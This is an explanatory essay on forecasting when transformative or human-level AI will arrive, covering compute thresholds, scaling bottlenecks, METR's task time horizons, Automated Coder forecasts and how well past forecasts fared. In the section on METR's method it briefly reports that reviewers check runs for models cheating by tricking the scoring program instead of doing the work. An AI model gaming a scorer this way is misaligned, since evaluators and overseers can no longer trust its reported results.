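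Epoch AI's staff guessed that people need about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge to tell a model's writing from a human's, because they miss most of the evidence. For Chinchilla, that comes to about 470 tokens, or a few paragraphs. To pass for human over a scientific paper of 5,600 tokens, a model would need to reduce its excess loss to about 0.02. Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the excess by about 30 per cent, so this would take seven such increases from Chinchilla's level, or 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Passing for human over 21,000 tokens, the middle of the range that Epoch AI considered, would take about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

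These figures are upper bounds, because a model can be competent without seeming human. A Go program can beat every human player with moves that no human would make. Developers need a model to imitate people this closely only if they can't find a less demanding way to give it the same ability.

The figures also depend heavily on the guess about how much slower human judges are, which Epoch AI put at a factor of about 10 to 290. At 290, the computation needed for the 5,600-token paper falls to about 10²⁶ FLOP, around ten times the largest training run of early 2023. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed narrowing the range with an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90 per cent sure who wrote it. The Turing tests described earlier are a rough substitute. They suggest that ordinary people judge slowly, but the method calls for trained experts.

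Barnett's own forecast in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023) used a soft upper limit of about 10³⁵ FLOP and a best guess of 10³² FLOP, give or take three orders of magnitude. After allowing for regulation, wars and errors in the framework, Barnett's median date for transformative AI was 2045, although the single most likely year was 2029.

Epoch AI's interactive model extrapolates the trends without such allowances and gives a median of 2029, with a 57 per cent chance by 2030. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the tool's original settings gave a median of 2036. Epoch AI then changed its assumptions about spending and algorithms and adjusted for the fact that the method gives an upper bound. These choices about inputs moved the median by seven years, which is a good reason not to treat it as a measurement.

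It is too soon to judge these dates. Barnett put the chance of transformative AI within four years, by May 2027, at about 1 per cent. One criterion for transformative AI was world output 30 per cent above its previous peak. Nothing close to that has happened, but this is a very weak test of a forecast that put the chance at only 1 per cent.

Cotra and Barnett both define transformative AI largely by its effect on growth, but their calculations estimate only the date of a training run. They assume that the run would produce a model able to do the relevant work, and that much faster growth would follow. Someone who doubts the second assumption can still use the date of the run to estimate when human-level language models will arrive. More recent forecasters have also looked for thresholds in what models can do. For example, the AI Futures Model originally set its effective-compute threshold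 from the length of coding tasks that models complete (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

### When developers can afford it

The computation used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year since the early 2010s. Algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute, which combines the two, has grown about tenfold a year or a little more. Several things have to keep growing to sustain this pace.

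| Input | Recent or projected growth | Where it becomes difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | About $61 million in 2023; about $10 billion by 2028 | The next tenfold increase would take hundreds of billions of dollars of investment |
| Electricity | AI chips use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 | Another tenfold increase would take about 40% |
| Training text | Needs to double each year if computation grows fourfold | Internet text runs out between 2030 and 2050, on a 2022 estimate |
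| Algorithms | About threefold a year | Research needs more people and more computation for experiments |

Text is probably the least rigid of these limits. If developers run short, they can have a model attempt many problems, keep the solutions that a checking program accepts, and train the next model on those. Shortages of money and electricity are harder to get around. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests that growth in computation will probably start to slow in about 2029.

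The table shows how much the slowdown matters by giving the year in which developers would reach each threshold. This simple calculation assumes that the largest training run of 2023 used 10²⁵ FLOP, and it counts all later progress in algorithms as extra computation. The rate after 2030 in the last column is only an illustration.

| Threshold (FLOP, with 2023 algorithms) | Growth of 10.7 times a year | Growth of 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times until 2030, then doubling |
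|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 2028 | 2032 | 2028 |
| 10³² | 2030 | 2036 | 2030 |
| 10³⁵ | 2033 | 2041 | 2039 |
| 10³⁸ | 2036 | 2046 | 2049 |

While growth is fast, a thousandfold error in the threshold changes the date by only three years. This helps explain how forecasters can disagree widely about the computation required and still name similar years. After a slowdown, the same error changes the date by ten years.

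### Human level by 2030, or a slowdown

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used this pattern to argue that the years to 2030 are unusually important. He was writing about AI that matches people at most knowledge work. He expected developers either to build systems good enough to speed up AI research by about 2030 or to see progress slow significantly.

Todd identified four drivers of progress. One was that developers were still building larger base models. Effective compute had grown about 300,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and if the trend continued, it would grow by the same factor again by about 2028. Another was that developers had learned to train models to reason with reinforcement learning, which was still cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek probably spent only about $1 million on computation for that stage of training its R1 model, so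 a large company could spend a thousand times as much.

Models could also think for longer. GPT-4o could usefully work on a problem for the equivalent of about a minute and o1 for about an hour, and Todd expected that time to keep increasing. Finally, developers were building better agents, for which small gains in reliability matter a great deal. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task 12 per cent of the time, but raising the rate per step to 99 per cent raises its success rate on the task to 82 per cent.

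All four depend on rapid growth in computation and in the number of researchers. Todd expected a training run of about $10 billion by 2028, which the largest companies could pay for out of profits. The run after that would be a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, and the next would cost trillions. Computation and the number of researchers would then have to grow more slowly, unless AI was earning enough to justify such sums or doing much of the research.

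Todd also set out the strongest case for the slowdown. Reinforcement learning works best when somebody can check the answer quickly, but much professional work is messy, drawn out and hard to check. AI might become superhuman at well-defined problems but remain a tool for everything else. Developers might then fail to earn enough to justify training runs that cost more than $10 billion, and progress would slow from about 2028.

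The claim about inputs is sound, because nothing can take a rising share of the world's money and electricity forever. But the odds of reaching human level before inputs slow down depend on the threshold. In the last column of the table, a threshold of 10³² FLOP is reached just before the slowdown, while one of 10³⁵ isn't reached until 2039. Chips would still get cheaper and algorithms would still improve after a slowdown, so human level could arrive in the 2030s even if nothing dramatic happens in 2030.

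Progress since March 2025 fits the more optimistic half of the argument, though the drivers have contributed unequally. Redwood Research noted that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pre-trained model, which suggests that OpenAI saw weaker returns from pre-training than from reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) revised the forecast for 2026 from slightly slower progress than in 2025 to decidedly faster progress. But those tasks are software projects whose results are easy to check, so success at them doesn't refute Todd's case for a slowdown.

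Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that human-level AI wouldn't necessarily be delayed much even if, as some sceptics think, language models never reach that level and AI needs a new approach. Lindy's Law is a rule of thumb that a thing will typically last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives even odds of an equally important invention within nine more years and a 25 per cent chance within three. Developers could then train the new kind of system in the data centres they already have. The rule is crude, and it doesn't show whether one such invention would be enough. It does show that someone can doubt language models will reach human level without concluding that human-level AI is far off.

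### Whether imitation stops at human level

Scaling laws may also give a reason to expect gradual change. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written on AI strategy, argued in 2023 that a model trained to predict human text gets its abilities by imitating people. As it improves, its output approaches what people would write, so its performance should level off near that of the best people. On this view, it is a mistake to project the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far beyond human ability. Cotton-Barratt thought this made it more likely that several years of very large economic change would come before anything stranger.

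By analogy, a student who learns chess only by copying grandmasters' games may become a grandmaster, but has no obvious way to become much better than one. A program that plays against itself and learns from who wins isn't limited in this way.

Imitation is somewhat less limiting than this suggests. To predict everyone's text, a model needs some knowledge of everyone's subject, so its knowledge can be broader than any one person's even if it is no deeper. Predicting text is also harder than writing it, and language models became better than people at prediction years ago. Cotton-Barratt also recognised that developers could exceed human level by training a model on a measure of success, or by letting it work longer on each answer and then training the next model on its better answers.

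Developers have since done the first of these on a large scale, through reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check. In autumn 2026, models helped solve mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, which they could not have done just by copying existing solutions. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing theory, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof-checking program Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had read and understood it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, appeared the same month. Papers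 dated 4 December give a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by an internal OpenAI model, with a Lean proof of the main result, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

The argument has failed as a claim about language models in general, but it remains plausible for work that no program can mark, such as deciding which product to build, calming an angry client or managing a team. Models still learn such work mainly from human examples and human ratings, and people can't easily train a model to perform better than they can recognise. Developers can use real outcomes instead, such as whether the client stayed, but those may take months to arrive and have many causes. If this limit is important, we would expect the contrast between the mathematical results and a score of 41.3 per cent on freelance projects, although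 poor visual skills could explain some of it.

That leaves a weaker case for gradual change than Cotton-Barratt's original one. Much paid work is hard to grade, so AI may stay near human level at it for years even while improving much faster at mathematics and programming. But a model that levelled off at the standard of a good professional could still work faster than one, and its owner could run thousands of copies at once, so the amount of work done could keep growing even if its quality did not improve.

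## Estimating a date from the length of tasks models complete

A forecaster can extend a trend in the work that models already do instead of guessing how much computation a human-level model needs. The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

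### How METR measures a horizon

METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has full instructions and a result that a program can score. METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. According to the blog emptysqua.re, they earned extra for speed or success and failed if they took more than eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.

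Next, METR gives the model a set of tools and has it attempt every task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as a model tricking the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / H₅₀)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, H₅₀ is the 50 per cent horizon, and b determines how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. The fitting program finds the values of H₅₀ and b that best match the model's successes and failures. The 80 per cent horizon is the value of t at which P is 0.8.

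For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two points imply that b is about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 a 94 per cent chance of completing a five-minute task and a 26 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour one. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99 per cent gives a horizon of about 30 seconds, so a model with a 50 per cent horizon of hours may still be unreliable on work that takes a person a few minutes.

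A 50 per cent success rate is also an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From two seconds to a working week

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) first reported that the horizon had grown from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling roughly every seven months.

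METR revised the task set in January 2026 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Among individual models, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half.

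| Model | 50% horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

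The Opus 4.6 figures come from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and those for Mythos Preview from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

METR published its next update on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal took these rounded figures from another news outlet. It is sensible to assume an error range at least as wide, in proportion, as the one for Mythos Preview.

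METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if the human times are all too long or too short by the typical difference between one person's time and another's, every horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3.

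### Extending the trend

If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every T days, then after t days it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

The time needed to reach a horizon H is T × log₂(H/H₀), where T is the doubling time and H₀ is the current horizon. Suppose H₀ is 40 hours on 20 November 2026, and a working year is 2,000 hours, which makes a working month about 167. A one-month horizon is then 4.2 times the current one, or 2.1 doublings away. Reaching it would take 404 days at 196 days per doubling, or 226 days at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months (about 110 days).

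GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon was about 5.5 times shorter than its 50 per cent horizon. If we also assume that this ratio still holds, the current 80 per cent horizon is 7.3 hours.

| Horizon | 50% success, long-run rate | 50% success, recent rate | 80% success, long-run rate | 80% success, recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working week | Already reached | Already reached | March 2028 | August 2027 |
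| One working month | December 2027 | July 2027 | April 2029 | March 2028 |
| One working year | November 2029 | July 2028 | March 2031 | April 2029 |

Requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 per cent delays every date by 2.5 doublings, which is 16 months at the long-run rate and 9 months at the recent one. This assumes that the 50 per cent horizon is about 5.5 times as long as the 80 per cent horizon, a ratio that may be out of date. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses models' scores on an index of other benchmarks to estimate an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. Starting from that estimate would bring the 80 per cent dates forward by more than six months.

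An error in the starting horizon affects the dates less than the choice of doubling time does. If 40 hours is too high by a factor of 2.3, the dates are about four months later at the recent rate and eight months later at the long-run rate. The choice of doubling time moves the date for a year-long task by 16 months at 50 per cent success and by almost two years at 80 per cent.

All of these dates fall within a short timeline, and the first ones are close. Sarma and colleagues suggest in their RAND report that planners should reconsider longer timelines once AI can complete software projects that take several weeks without help. If this trend continues, AI will do so in 2027 with a 50 per cent success rate.

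### From a horizon to automated coding

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has used METR's trend to estimate the date of a milestone it calls the *Automated Coder*. An AI company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the original version of the group's model, a forecaster chose the 80 per cent horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The model then estimated how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon and when developers would have that much.

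The forecaster also had to decide whether each doubling would come faster than the last. One reason to expect this is that someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few extra skills to manage a two-year one. If doublings do speed up, the horizon could go to infinity at a finite date, and the forecast would be much earlier than a constant doubling time suggests.

At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need a horizon of three years, and his median date for one was late 2029. His colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why they had moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 by April. Newer models and METR's revised tasks had persuaded them that the trend was faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.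 Kokotajlo also reduced the required horizon to one year because he was so impressed by Opus 4.6.

A calculation with a constant doubling time shows how much these inputs matter. Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours implies an 80 per cent horizon of about 2.2 hours, using GPT-5's ratio. Reaching a three-year horizon from there takes 11.4 doublings, which would end in spring 2031 at 5.5 months each. Reaching a one-year horizon takes 9.8 doublings, which would end in mid-2029 at 4 months each. The changed inputs bring the date forward by two years, and about six months of that comes from a judgement about what one model was like to use. Kokotajlo's actual medians were earlier than both dates because the calculation leaves out any speed-up in the doubling.

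By August the group thought this method had "huge weaknesses". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The group added two methods, one extrapolating AI companies' revenue and the other *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies. It preferred the uplift method, which assumes that the gain above 1 doubles at regular intervals, so an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, then 5. The resulting dates were only slightly earlier than April's.

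The November revision was much larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is a more demanding milestone, reached when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, an even chance that it would arrive before 2029.

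The change was mainly due to a METR report on Anthropic and had little to do with time horizons. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent.

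Forecasters should change their minds when their model gives a result less than a 4 per cent chance and it happens, provided the result is right. But the speed-up is an estimate with a wide range, and at the bottom of METR's range much of the surprise would probably disappear. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The new dates deserve some weight, but less than they would if the evidence were public.

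### Too few long tasks

A test can't distinguish between two models that both pass nearly all of it. According to Metavert, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took a person 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. One sign that a model is nearing the test's limit is an error range that stretches upwards. The top of GPT-4's range was about four times the bottom, while the top of Opus 4.6's was twelve times the bottom. Another sign is a result that changes with small details of the analysis. METR first estimated about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then lowered this to about 12 after correcting a mistake.

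The human times are also less reliable for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The November update has longer tasks, but their lengths are estimates too, so a one-week horizon depends partly on a judgement of how much work fills a week. ErnestScribbler points out that if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would be wrong.

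### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to score, and it has found that agents do worse on messier ones. Agents also succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running a scoring program.

AI companies' records of their own work give a rough idea of the gap. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. That suggests a 50 per cent horizon of perhaps two or three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. Results vary widely between types of task, and the same agents fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models.

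The gap seems to be larger when the work has to be more reliable. Naam calculates that at 80 per cent success, horizons estimated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam puts OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon at about 12 minutes. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would lag behind METR's trend by a year and a half at the recent doubling rate, or 2.7 years at the long-run rate. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October, which would mean the delay is growing.

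Naam's comparison also has problems. The METR side is an estimate from other benchmarks, some of the tasks that researchers hand to agents may be impossible for anyone, and four months is a short period for measuring a growth rate. But other evidence supports the general finding. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

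METR's reliance on software tasks is a separate problem, because a model could handle messy programming well and still be poor at other work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by factors of ten or more. Epoch AI finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, models designed new tests of AI for METR to use, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. For such work, the long-run doubling time is a safer assumption than the recent one, and even that may be too short.

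### Where the trend starts

Forecasters can get very different dates from the same data, depending on which model they start the trend from. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, these rates would lead to a one-year horizon in November 2029, November 2028 and April 2028. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend was real. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached a horizon half that length.

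Part of the apparent acceleration may come from the task-length scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks of two minutes, but difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so a trend that starts in 2023 or 2024 includes it.

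The easy stretch can't fully explain the faster rate, however. Horizons went from one hour in early 2025 to about 40 hours in November 2026, which is 5.3 doublings at about four months each, all above 30 minutes. The faster rate is probably the better guide for the next year or so. Extending it to 2029 or beyond is riskier, because developers may no longer be able to increase computing power as quickly by then.

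### From a long task to a whole job

A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day's work in a job, because METR times people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task in 20 minutes, and most of the work they do in the other 100 minutes may depend on knowing the company and its customers.

It is also unclear what horizon a job requires. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one. Many jobs consist of separate short tasks. A claims handler might deal with 2,000 one-hour cases a year, and a model would need only a one-hour horizon to take over, but at a success rate much closer to 99 per cent than to 50. A building project manager's work can't be divided as neatly, because a decision in March limits what is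 possible in October, so that job might need a horizon of a year or more.

Forecasters can notice this failure by comparing horizons with what employers do. If models pass the horizon a forecaster named and companies still need people for the work, the forecaster named the wrong horizon or left out something else the job requires. OpenAI is a good place to look because its staff have the best models and know how to use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still decided what to work on and which results to pursue.

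## Correcting a forecast by the record of earlier ones

A forecaster who has worked out a date can check how earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out. If most of them predicted dates that were too late, the new date should probably move earlier. The size of the correction, and sometimes its direction, depends on how the forecaster scores the old forecasts.

### Rules for scoring

A forecast needs criteria, fixed in advance, for deciding whether it came true. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) asks when AI will solve one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. A solution counts only if an AI found it independently and a peer-reviewed journal published it. An OpenAI model solved one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The question stays open until a journal publishes a qualifying solution,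 so a forecast of 2026 could be scored as wrong even though the model solved the problem that year.

It also matters whether a forecaster gives a median or a most likely year. The median is the date by which they see an even chance of the event. The most likely year is often earlier, because delays can be very long. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 5 per cent in each later year. Their most likely year is 2027, but their median is the end of 2030, when the chances add up to 50 per cent. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the scenario in *AI 2027* around their most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. If 2027 passes without AGI, that alone won't show that their medians were wrong.

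Both the midpoints and the intervals of forecasts need scoring. Over many questions, about 80 per cent of a forecaster's 80 per cent intervals should contain the true answer. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in August 2026 Kokotajlo gave an 80 per cent chance that an Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, which is much harder to prove wrong.

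Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* applies this test to a survey of 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter and its posts on X. They made their forecasts around the start of 2025, and about a third gave intervals.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
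| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The last column averages 77 per cent, so these forecasters judged their own uncertainty fairly well, except about revenue. Some of their benchmark forecasts were too high and others too low, so they did not consistently underestimate AI. A larger and more varied panel mostly underestimated it.

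### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and Todd's review

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote out their reasons. In early results summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), experts expected people to use generative AI in 18 per cent of work hours in 2030, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024, and AI to use 7 per cent of US electricity by then.

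*Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but a reader objected that this misreported the answers. Wladawsky-Berger instead describes the 23 per cent as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario as the best match for 2030. That would make it a forecast of other people's opinions, not the probability of rapid progress.

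Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that the years to 2030 would be decisive, joined the panel that August. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares his and others' forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
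| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Todd judges that three of his five formal forecasts were within his intervals and that the other two were much too low. He had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 per cent only in 2030. His forecast that leading AI companies would reach a combined revenue of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

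He gives two main reasons for the misses. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought too much in percentage points. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

A score can't double once it passes 50 per cent, so odds, the number of successes per failure, are a better measure across the whole range. On FrontierMath the odds rose from 0.02 at the end of 2024 to 0.69 a year later and about 16 by September 2026. They grew by roughly 34 per cent a month in 2025 and 42 per cent a month in 2026. Someone who had extended the 2025 rate for another year would have forecast a score of 96 per cent for the end of 2026. Much of the apparent surprise comes from extrapolating the score instead of the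 odds.

### Which forecasters came closest

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows a much worse record for the leaders. Only one of its five settled predictions came true, which was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing claims. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd measures how late it was, which is more useful for correcting a date.

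Experts do not always beat superforecasters, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Over 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The recent gap may therefore be specific to AI, where expecting modest change has led to poor forecasts. The groups still disagree about future AI progress. In a pilot study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts put the chance that developers would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years at 20 per cent, while superforecasters put it at 8 per cent.

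### What AI researchers expected

Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the December 2024 survey. Todd reports that the survey's median date for AI solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, but AI did it about 28 years earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 AI also settled the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939.

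Other forecasters came closer but were still too late. LEAP's experts gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd gave a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. The Metaculus question had just 17 forecasters, and their median was December 2035, even though its criteria were stricter than the researchers'. The choice of forecasters seems to have mattered more than the wording of the question in this case.

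Wording makes a large difference elsewhere in the surveys. The 69-year gap mentioned earlier comes from the 2023 survey, which asked some researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" and others about "full automation of labor". AI Impacts defines the second as the point when machines *could be built* to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. That definition doesn't require companies to deploy the machines, although Sarma and colleagues say it does. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too, so the two dates should be close together. The gap suggests that many respondents hadn't settled on a date before they saw the question.

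Researchers can also ask either for the chance by a given year, such as 2043, or for the year in which the chance will reach 50 per cent. The first question tends to produce later dates. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. Suppose three respondents put the chance by 2050 at 90, 40 and 35 per cent. The year in which the group's combined chance reaches 50 per cent falls before 2050 if analysts use the mean, which is 55 per cent, and after 2050 if they use the median, which is 40 per cent.

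Answers can change quickly even when the question stays the same. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence as 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the preliminary results for 2022. In the survey a year later, it was 2047. The surveys are a good record of what researchers believed, but a forecaster shouldn't give much weight to the exact dates.

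### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made unusually specific predictions, so readers can estimate how fast events have moved compared with the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, gave each numerical prediction a multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means events kept pace, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company's valuation reaching $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so the multiplier is about a third on a simple count of months.

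The graders then averaged the multipliers within each category, such as computing power, and averaged those category averages. The result in February 2026 was about 65 per cent. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave 75 per cent, but seven of them were about computing power, and the graders didn't want that category to dominate.

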